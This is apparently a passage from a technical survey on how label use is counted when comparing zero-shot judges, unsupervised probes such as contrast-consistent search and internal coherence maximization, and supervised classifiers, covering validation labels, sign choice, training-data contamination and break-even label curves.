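Li and colleagues also found that tuning mattered less than the choice of method. Two linear probes that used no validation data beat the averaging classifier by 1.9 and 1.5 points, even when the classifier's proportion was set using the test data.

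Yet the old practice continues in *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a "training-free" method that combines several layers of CLIP and uses validation labels to set each layer's weight. Following convention, the paper doesn't count these labels toward the number of shots. For ImageNet, it chooses settings and reports scores on the same 50,000 images, as two earlier methods did.

To their credit, they also measured what the validation labels contributed. On EuroSAT with four shots, or 40 labels, they compared LAMP with a baseline that uses only CLIP's final output:

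| Validation labels | All labels | Gain over the baseline with two versions of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | Almost none: the search rejected the extra layers in 19 of 20 runs |
| 40 | 80 | 3.3 and 4.9 points |
| 5,400 | 5,440 | 5.3 and 6.7 points |

All three rows are four-shot results by the usual convention. Most of the gain needed only 40 validation labels, but these bring the total to 80, twice the number reported for the method. When a task has no validation set of its own, *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses retrieved data to choose settings instead.

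### A probe that can't tell true from false

Choosing a sign takes less information than choosing a prompt, but some unsupervised probes are useless without it. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced as a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without using labels. It has four steps:

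1. Turn each question into a pair of opposite statements, for example "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No".
2. Run the language model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, this removes the difference that comes from the wording itself.
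4. Train a probe to give the two versions opposite scores.

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to the two versions, training minimises the following loss, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) writes it out:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-p_i^+-p_i^-)^2 + \min(p_i^+,p_i^-)^2\right]$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

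But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01. A probe that assigns high scores to true statements and one that assigns high scores to false statements are equally good by this measure, so training can end with either. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the usual solution is to compare the probe with the labels and reverse it if its accuracy is below 0.5. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that the original paper also described a solution that uses conjunctions instead of labels. Such a check is possible because "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone.

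Reversing a probe's sign changes its AUROC from A to 1 − A, so a researcher who always keeps the better sign reports the larger of the two. If half of all random directions scored 0.4 and half scored 0.6, their average would be 0.5, but the researcher would report 0.6 for every one. It is therefore fair to compare a CCS probe with random probes whose signs were chosen the same way, but not with 0.5. The researcher has no such choice with a prompted judge, because the meaning of "Yes" fixes its sign in advance.

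A few labeled answers are enough to find the sign of a good probe. If the probe is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five labeled answers picks the correct sign 94% of the time. If the probe is right only 60% of the time, a vote over five picks the correct sign 68% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100 labeled answers. Weak probes therefore need the most labels, and their reported scores can also gain the most from a free choice of sign.

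### Label-free methods on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran the broadest of these tests. Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate judgements out of a language model without labels, with the long-term aim of using it on tasks that people can't check. They suspected that earlier test datasets had been too convenient, and compared the following methods on less convenient ones:

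| Method | What it learns from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The instruction alone | Floor |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | Examples with meaningless labels | Floor |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Examples that the model labelled itself, over several rounds | Under test |
| Few-shot prompt with correct labels | Correctly labelled examples | Ceiling |
| Random probe | Nothing | Floor |
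| CCS | Pairs of opposite statements | Under test |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction in which the pairs differ most | Under test |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labels for an easier task, comparing numbers | Under test |
| CCS plus easy-to-hard | Both of these together | Under test |
| Ensembles | Many random probes or PCA directions, weighted by agreement or by success on the easy task | Under test |
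| Supervised probe | Correct labels for the task | Ceiling |

The bootstrapped prompt is a cheaper relative of internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that are consistent with one another.

Two choices behind these results used labels for the task itself. All the probes read the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the completely unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues also chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. Both choices favour CCS, and the supervised ceiling might have been higher on a layer chosen to suit it. But most of the results are failures, and the extra help given to the losing methods makes those failures more convincing.

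Their first challenge was a distracting feature that is more salient to the model than truth. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt also said that a professor favoured a randomly chosen answer. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense usually changed it by less than 2.

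Naturally occurring features caused more trouble. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the predictions of every method except the ensembles of PCA directions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit, all the methods, including those ensembles, tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness, except the bootstrapped prompt. Cluster-norm, a method designed to deal with such features, didn't noticeably help on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion.

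Canavan and colleagues tested the second challenge, imbalance, on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sequences, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the smaller 8B model, where CCS had scored 0.75 with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that scores were already low with balanced data, partly because of distracting features such as length.

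The third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good detector should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the total variance that comes from the mathematics scores (M) when the opinion scores (P) get equal weight:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(M)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P)+\tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_M-\mu_P)^2}$$

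The share is close to 100% when the opinions all score near the middle of the mathematics scores, and 50% when both kinds of question have the same distribution of scores. Every method tested stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Some of the unsupervised probes learned to tell mathematics from politics, while the bootstrapped prompt classed all the liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture is unrealistic, which makes this the weakest of the three tests.

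### Balanced data contains label information

The imbalance results also matter for ordinary benchmarks, because most are balanced, and balancing a dataset takes labels. If 1% of command sequences are malicious, collecting 100 malicious examples means checking about 10,000 sequences. Canavan and colleagues' mathematics data started with one correct and one incorrect solution per question, and pairing them required knowing which solutions were correct.

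CCS benefits from this through its averaging step. In a simplified model, the activations of a "Yes" statement are the sum of a part that comes from the word "Yes" and a truth signal of +1 or −1. If a share q of the statements is true, the average truth signal is 2q − 1, and subtracting it leaves a signal with variance

$$1-(2q-1)^2 = 4q(1-q)$$

When 99% of the statements are true, the signal has only 4% of the variance it has in balanced data, and the probe has to find it among everything else that varies in the text. When all of the statements are true, the signal has no variance.

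The mathematics results only partly fit this model. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the model predicts. But when all of them were incorrect, the two methods did at least as well as with balanced data. The model can't explain this result, which also surprised Canavan and colleagues.

Few-shot learning makes a similar assumption when it provides the same number of examples for every class. In medicine, someone has to search for cases of rare diseases to fill such a set. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (2025) tested few-shot methods for medical images with the natural class imbalance and without a validation set. The methods lost accuracy throughout, and sometimes did worse than the zero-shot model they were meant to improve.

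### Is a handful of labels a fair allowance?

Defenders of current practice can reply that nearly everyone has a few labels. An operator will want to check some of a detector's decisions before installing it, and those checks are enough to find the sign of a good probe. On this view, an evaluation that allows no labels tests a situation that hardly ever arises.

The reply is convincing for signs, but less so for choosing between many versions of a method. In *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to choose the best of a set of text classifiers with as few labels as possible. On a collection of news articles, 387 well-chosen labels worked as well as 2,000, though 387 is still more than a handful. On Amazon reviews, the classifier they chose without labels was 9.5 points worse than the best available, and labelling a fifth of the validation set barely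 changed the gap.

The reply also fails for tasks where nobody can check whether an answer is right, because nobody can supply five labelled answers for them. Unsupervised elicitation would be most useful on these tasks, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail on them without anyone noticing.

To measure how much this matters for a particular detector, researchers could fix the candidate prompts and layers in advance, then repeat the whole selection with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 labeled answers, drawn in their natural proportions. With no labels, they would take the prompt and layer from an unrelated task and find the sign by an unsupervised method. They would score each choice on test data not used in the selection, and train a supervised probe on the same labeled answers at every step. Calling the judge zero-shot would be harmless if it scored 0.79 with no labels and 0.80 with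 1,000. But if it scored only 0.72 with no labels, a paper that reported 0.80 and a label budget of zero would be crediting the judge with eight points that came from the labels.

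## Does earlier training on the task count as supervision?

A zero-shot judge's underlying model may already have been trained on thousands of graded answers. Papers rarely count those labels because usually only the model's developer can. Whether the labels make a comparison unfair depends on what the training data contained and whether the other method also benefited from it.

### Leaked answers, practice and preferences

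The most serious case is a leak, in which the training data contain the test questions and their answers. The model may then score highly only because it memorised them, and adjusting label budgets cannot fix that.

Leaks are hard to detect. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) uses a common check, which is to cut a question off partway, have the model finish it, and measure how closely the result matches the original wording. Different checks can disagree. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) applied a method called STAMP to seven models and found signs of leaks in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, a multilingual paraphrase test. For Flores, a translation test, earlier methods had flagged all seven models, but STAMP flagged only 1.2% of the pairs.

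A model can also train on other examples of the task without seeing the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next question, while the second can follow a familiar pattern. Such training helps even when developers remove leaked test material. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) deleted passages that shared runs of 8 to 13 words with its main benchmarks and found that models still improved when the remaining training text resembled the tasks.

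Earlier training on examples of a task with their answers is effectively supervision, since a supervised method uses its labels in the same way. Testing on new examples doesn't remove the effect of that training. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) tests language models on artificial series and on stock prices from after their training data ended. The models can't have memorised those prices, but their training may have included other forecasting examples with answers.

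Post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant, using general human preferences. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, note that the developers of Llama 2's chat models used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. Such training is close to direct practice for picking the more helpful of two replies, but for a task like checking the capital of Australia, it probably helps mainly by teaching the model to follow the instruction.

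### Task examples in instruction data

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) made the first systematic study of earlier training on a task as a problem for zero-shot and few-shot evaluation. They tested twelve models, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA, on 16 classification tasks and one task of writing database queries.

Two of the models, Alpaca and Vicuna, were versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions and responses that their developers had published. Li and Flanigan searched this data for text patterns typical of each classification task, then read the matches to check that they really were examples of it. They also measured how far each model's score had moved from LLaMA's. Grouping their results by what the search found gives:

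| Task examples found | Cases | Cases better than LLaMA | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 33 | 5 | 5 | +10.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −5.4% |
| None | 18 | 4 | −2.3% |

The remaining eight cases involved tasks with no distinctive pattern to search for. A few dozen examples among thousands of instructions were associated with a sizeable gain, but in only five cases. Three of these are Vicuna's results on closely related tasks, two of which have the same number of examples, 33, and may share them. Scores also changed a lot on tasks without any examples, with Alpaca gaining 24.2% on one and Vicuna losing 23.2% on another.

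Li and Flanigan also asked the models to write out training examples for each task, which many of the GPT-3 models could do. In 51 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no examples. The model significantly beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, in only one of those pairs.

This poor result for zero-shot methods is partly due to weak models. The open models scored close to the majority baseline even on older datasets, which they could have trained on. A dataset's release date also doesn't guarantee that it was new to a model. The creators of FOMC, a dataset about monetary policy, had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI later trained on those queries.

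The figure of one in 51 is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. But greater capability doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes later work on machine translation in which leaked test data inflated the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

### Giving every model the same practice

If nobody can find out how much each model has already been trained on a task, researchers can train all of them on it enough for the earlier differences to matter less. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners used to high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

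They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, and estimated the lead of models trained after November 2023 with the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the accuracy of guessing and c_e is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

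Most of the newer models' advantage probably came from practice with multiple-choice questions rather than from memorising the tests. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually measure the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as options A to D. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

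Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general procedure and applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks:

1. Take the benchmark's own training set, with at least 1,000 examples and at most 50,000.
2. Fine-tune each model on it for five passes, at three different learning rates.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on a validation set.
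4. Score these versions on the test set and rank the models.

They measured how well two benchmarks agreed on the ranking with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

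Train-before-test can help explain why one judge beats another. Suppose two judges score 0.80 and 0.74, and both score 0.85 after fine-tuning on the same marked answers. The first judge's lead then probably came from earlier training on the task. An operator who plans only to prompt the model should still choose the first judge, but one who plans to fine-tune has no reason to prefer it. Train-before-test can't show whether a judge beats a probe, because fine-tuning turns the judge into a supervised method.

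Fine-tuning every model before the test could also change what developers aim for. *Leaderboard Incentives* models competition between developers as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model first creates exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

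### When there is no good training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Even where training data exist, the result can depend on which data are used. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

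Wang and Heckel's alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs one labelled example. In the first stage, the model repeatedly answers that one question and gets a reward when it is right. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, without seeing the labels, and gets a reward for every answer that matches the majority. To check for overfitting, they trained models on half of a test and found almost the same accuracy on both halves.

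The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel also compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average. After all the models received the same two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared, although the versions that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

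Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress reflected familiarity with the task. That is plausible, since training on majority votes can't give a model facts it never produces. But the 27-point gap is based on scores from several papers, which may have used different prompts, and those differences may explain some of it.

The single label mattered a great deal. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model trained only with majority votes answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers receive the full reward whether or not they are right. Majority voting also works poorly for programming tasks, where correct programs can differ. On GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning on a training set took 32 times as long.

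### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues went a step further and used no labels at all. Their method, internal coherence maximization, assumes that pretraining has already given the model concepts such as truth. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the rest. For questions x with labels y, the score is

$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled examples}) - I$$

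where I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without I, the search could give every example the same label, which would make each label easy to predict.

The search starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, possibly one that already has a label.
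2. Show the model the other labelled examples and assign the label that it finds most probable.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

There are at least two coherent ways to label the claims that the capital of Australia is Sydney, that it is Canberra, that the capital of Canada is Toronto, and that it is Ottawa. The labels "false, true, false, true" follow the facts, while "true, false, true, false" marks popular mistakes as true. The method succeeds only if the first pattern is more natural to the model.

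Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources and measured how accurately each model then judged new answers:

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Internal coherence maximization | 77.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. CCS, the unsupervised probe, reached only 67.0% and 63.0%, even with the layer and sign that gave it the highest accuracy.

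Wen and colleagues call the comparison with GPT-4o unfair to their own method, because GPT-4o is a larger model and its post-training used human labels. This makes the win more impressive, but it doesn't show that Llama judges answers better than GPT-4o does, because GPT-4o had disadvantages too. It judged every answer without labelled examples to compare it with, whereas the search could use the labels it had already assigned. Labels from Llama may also suit Llama better. In another experiment, labels from the search worked better than equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to correct ones.

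Leaks could also explain some of the success, and nobody outside Meta can search Llama's training data to check. Wen and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, partly because the untuned models did little better than guessing when prompted (48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA). This is weak evidence, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models can score at chance just from lack of practice with the format. An experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet, using data that were not in its pretraining, gives a better argument. An assistant trained with labels from a scaled-up version of the search matched one trained with human labels on average, though it did worse on mathematics and coding.

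Wen and colleagues tested the limits of internal coherence maximization with pairs of poems they generated, in which only one poem mentioned the sun and that one counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the search performed at chance level. The model can easily recognise the word "sun", but nothing in its training connects the sun with quality, so only labels could have revealed the rule. The method can therefore recover only concepts that the model already holds and associates with the task. Its label budget is zero because human writing supplied those concepts during pretraining. When another concept is more salient than the intended one, as in the stress tests of unsupervised elicitation, the method may recover the wrong concept.

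### Human choices in unlabelled data

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that training without labels can still involve human supervision. Lao writes about computer vision, where people choose which photographs to take and which to put in a dataset. Photographers tend to centre one object, so a model trained on their pictures gets a strong hint about what counts as an object.

Training methods can rely on such choices. Contrastive learning, for example, teaches a model to treat two altered versions of an image as the same thing, which makes more sense for a photograph of one tiger than for one of a crowded street. Lao points out that DINO, a family of models trained without labels, became less accurate when developers added more general images to collections of pictures that mostly showed single objects.

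One objection to this view is that nothing would count as unsupervised, because every learning system depends on human choices. Lao accepts that no method is free of assumptions and asks only that papers state them: which pretrained model they use, where its data came from, who filtered it and how, and whether anyone tuned the model on the evaluation data.

That is a sensible rule for disclosure, but it gives no way to count supervision. A centred photograph and a marked answer both reflect human judgement, but the marked answer gives far more information about whether "Sydney" is right. Adding the two together would make label budgets meaningless. Some unlabelled text, such as a film review that ends with a star rating, does contain something close to a label. Training on such reviews gives a model practice at judging them, even though nobody wrote the ratings for that purpose.

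### When both methods use the same model

The usual reply to these worries is that both methods share the same pretraining. If a probe is trained on the activations of the same model that receives the prompt, both methods can draw on any leaks, practice and preferences in that model's weights. The comparison of SAPLMA with P(True) on LLaMA-3 8B was of this kind. The reply works well when the question is how best to use a given model.

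But earlier training on the task may not help prompting and probing equally. Prompting works only if the model can express what it knows in the required format, whereas a probe can use information that the model doesn't express, so practice with the format helps prompting more. On TruthfulQA, the untuned Llama model was right 60% of the time when prompted, and 90.9% of the time after fine-tuning on labels it had helped to generate. A probe's lead on an untuned model might therefore shrink after post-training. Leaked test data can also distort the ranking if memorised answers help one method more than the other.

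The reply fails when the judge is a different model from the one the probe reads, because the judge has had its own pretraining and post-training. It also fails when the supervised method starts from scratch or from a much smaller model, as in many comparisons between fine-tuned small models and prompted large ones.

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares semi-supervised image classification methods, which use unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, with CLIP, which had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images. PromptSRC, the strongest version of CLIP in the comparison, fits its prompts to the same number of labels as the semi-supervised methods.

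| Images | Labels | Best semi-supervised method | PromptSRC | CLIP without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 40 | 88.6% | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 32 × 32 pixels | 400 | 55.7% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 32 × 32 pixels | 10,000 | 77.4% | 70.1% | 46.0% |
| STL-10, 96 × 96 pixels | 1,000 | 94.8% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

CLIP beat every semi-supervised method on STL-10 without using any labels, but the semi-supervised methods usually did better on the tiny CIFAR images. Low resolution seems to be part of the reason, since shrinking the STL-10 images to 16 × 16 pixels cut CLIP's accuracy without labels to 49.3%.

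Lv and colleagues call the comparison fair because they matched the number of labels. It is fair for someone who has 1,000 labelled photographs and can download CLIP for free. But it can't show whether unlabelled images are a worse source of information than captions, because only CLIP was trained on captions, many of which people wrote to describe the picture. To find out what unlabelled images add, researchers would have to start the semi-supervised methods from CLIP's weights.

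## How many labels does a supervised method need to win?

A probe will often lose to a prompted judge when trained on ten labelled answers, but will often win when trained on enough of them. The break-even point is the number of labels at which the two match. For text classification, published break-even points range from 30 labels to more than 14,000. The task and the models explain much of this range, but researchers also count labels and measure uncertainty differently.

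### Drawing a label curve

A label curve shows how a method's score changes with the number of labels. To draw one for the probe, a researcher would:

1. Set aside a test set and choose several budgets, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels.
2. Shuffle the remaining labelled answers, then train on the first 25, the first 50 and so on. Each sample contains the smaller ones, so a change in score comes from the added labels instead of a fresh draw.
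3. Repeat this with 20 or more shuffles.
4. Add any labels used to choose settings to each budget.
5. Plot the mean score and its spread against the total, draw the judge's score as a horizontal line, and mark where the curve crosses it.

In the following invented example, the judge scores 0.80. The probe's developer also used the same 500 marked answers at every budget to choose the layer the probe reads.

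| Training labels | With 500 validation labels | Probe's mean AUROC | Standard deviation over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 525 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 550 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 600 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 700 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 900 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The probe breaks even at 100 labels if the researcher counts only training labels, and at 600 if validation labels count too. But someone with 600 labels wouldn't hold back 500 of them to choose a layer. With a more sensible split, the break-even point is probably somewhere in between. The researcher can find it by making every choice within the label budget, for instance by training on 80 labels and choosing the layer on another 20. The judge's labels count as well. If its developer chose the prompt on the same 500 answers, the judge used 500 labels, and the probe needs only 100 more.

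The spread matters because an operator usually labels data once and gets a single draw. At 100 training labels, the probe would lose to the judge in about half the draws. At 200 labels, the probe's mean score is one standard deviation above the judge's score, so it would still lose in about one draw in six.

*CHAIR* (2025) shows that a supervised method's results can depend heavily on which examples are drawn for training. It tests a seven-parameter classifier that helps a language model choose between possible answers, using 1 to 20 labelled questions and 50 random draws at each size. With only a few questions, many draws improved on the model without the classifier, but a sizeable group did much worse. About 15 questions were enough for a fairly dependable gain. Each question came with several candidate answers, so the number of labels was higher than the number of questions.

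When each training sample uses most of the available labels, the spread in scores between samples can look too small. If a researcher has only 500 labelled answers to draw from, two random samples of 400 will share about 320 of them, so their scores will be similar partly because of this overlap.

### A hundred labels on average

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned models with and without a prompt and used label curves to compare how much data each version needed to reach the same score. A prompt was often worth hundreds of labelled examples, and about 3,500 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

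In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) asked how many labels a small fine-tuned model (BERT or RoBERTa) needs to beat a large prompted one (such as GPT-4o mini or LLaMA-3 8B). They increased the number of labels from 10 to the whole training set, repeating the fine-tuning 100 times and most of the prompting 20 times.

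They defined two break-even points. At the first, the fine-tuned model's mean score overtakes the prompted model's. At the second, it is still ahead after subtracting one standard deviation from its own mean and adding one to the prompted model's. The table compares the best models of each kind:

| Dataset and task | Classes | Zero-shot prompt, by mean | Zero-shot prompt, allowing for variance | Few-shot prompt, by mean |
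|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| CoLA, grammar | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
| BoolQ, questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| AG News, topics | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| TREC, types of question | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| SNIPS, requests to an assistant | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| DBPedia, topics | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The paper's headline result is that small models need about 100 labels on average. That figure summarises results across many models and is a poor guide to any one of these tasks. None of the zero-shot break-even points by mean is close to 100. Their median is 195 and their average is 680, mostly because of BoolQ.

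Allowing for variance raised the number of labels needed by 100–200% on average across all the comparisons. The average increase in the table is only 61% for comparisons with zero-shot prompts alone. Few-shot prompting varied more because its score depended heavily on which examples went into the prompt. On CoLA, BoolQ and SNIPS, fine-tuning never passed the stricter test against few-shot prompting, even with all the labels. The two methods are too close on these tasks for a single run to show which is better.

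Pecher and colleagues developed one prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for every general model. Other models might have done better with prompts of their own, in which case the reported break-even point is too low. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the prompted models had trained on the test datasets, which would make the break-even point too high.

### Newer models on both sides

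*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* repeats this comparison with models from 2026. The zero-shot model is Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. The supervised models are DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model of the kind people have fine-tuned for years, and Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. For Qwen, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They drew five samples at each label budget for DeBERTa and three for Qwen, and counted a supervised model as winning only when the 95% interval for its lead over Jev was entirely above zero.

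| Dataset and task | Classes | DeBERTa overtakes Jev at | Qwen overtakes Jev at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hate speech | 3 | 100–250 labels | 100 or fewer |
| FPB, financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC, types of question | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64, requests to an assistant | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant | 150 | Not clearly, even with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

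On TREC, which both studies used, fine-tuning needed 30 labels to beat the best zero-shot prompt in 2024. In 2026, DeBERTa's mean score passed Jev's at roughly 765 labels. The studies used different models, prompts and samples, but a 25-fold increase is hard to explain without a much better zero-shot model. Supervised methods have improved too, since Qwen's mean score passed Jev's at about 150 labels.

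The number of classes isn't a reliable guide to how many labels a supervised method needs. Break-even points rose with the number of classes in the 2026 study, but Pecher and colleagues found that two-class tasks needed the most labels. Hate speech may be the most useful case for an operator, because Jev did poorly on it. Jev's macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, was 0.51, while a word-count classifier reached 0.65 with the full training set.

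These break-even points leave out the validation labels. At every budget, the researchers used a full validation set of 498 to 2,994 examples to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. On HateXplain, counting the 1,921 validation examples raises the break-even range from 100–250 labels to 2,021–2,171. How much those labels helped depends on the dataset. When the researchers chose checkpoints using only labels within the budget, DeBERTa's break-even range on HWU64 stayed the same, but Qwen's narrow win on CLINC150 disappeared.

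The choice of supervised method also matters when labels are few. In *Does Fine-tuning a Classifier Help in Low-budget Scenarios?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2024) found that with few labels, fine-tuning a complex model added little over a simple classifier on a pretrained model's features. Larger language models can need even fewer labels. When Pecher and colleagues tuned models such as Mistral-7B to follow the task's instructions, ten labels gave nearly the same score as the full training set.

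A supervised method sometimes needs very few labels to win. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compares prompted language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tabular data, on 32 datasets. With 16 labelled examples, TabPFN-3 Plus had an average AUROC of 0.753, while the four larger language models scored between 0.649 and 0.714 without labels. TabPFN-3 Plus was 3.9 points ahead of the best of them, although the paper calls their performance comparable, so on average it needed fewer than 16 labels to match them.

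A comparison without a learning curve can mislead people who have fewer labels than the researchers did. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models beat prompted models at least 100 times their size on a political science classification task, and advises political scientists that buying access to a large model is no substitute for fine-tuning. That is good advice for someone with a similar training set, but someone with 50 labels can't tell from this result which method to use.

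### When the zero-shot model gets the labels too

Plotting zero-shot performance as a horizontal line against the number of labels assumes that the method's user will ignore the labels. Someone who has collected 500 labels could also use them to improve the prompt.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested both uses. They first replaced the published method in 24 papers with Jev, without giving it labels. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. Those 12 included all eight test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's own labels, but only four of the 38 where it had.

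They then took 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short and gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus 376 to 1,000 validation labels. One method left Jev's weights alone. A language model rewrote the questions put to Jev over several rounds, and a logistic regression turned Jev's answers into a final label. They measured how much of the gap between Jev with a plain prompt and the published method each approach closed:

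| Use of the labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
| Fine-tuning a small model such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 59% |
| Rewriting Jev's questions and fitting a regression to its answers | 72% |
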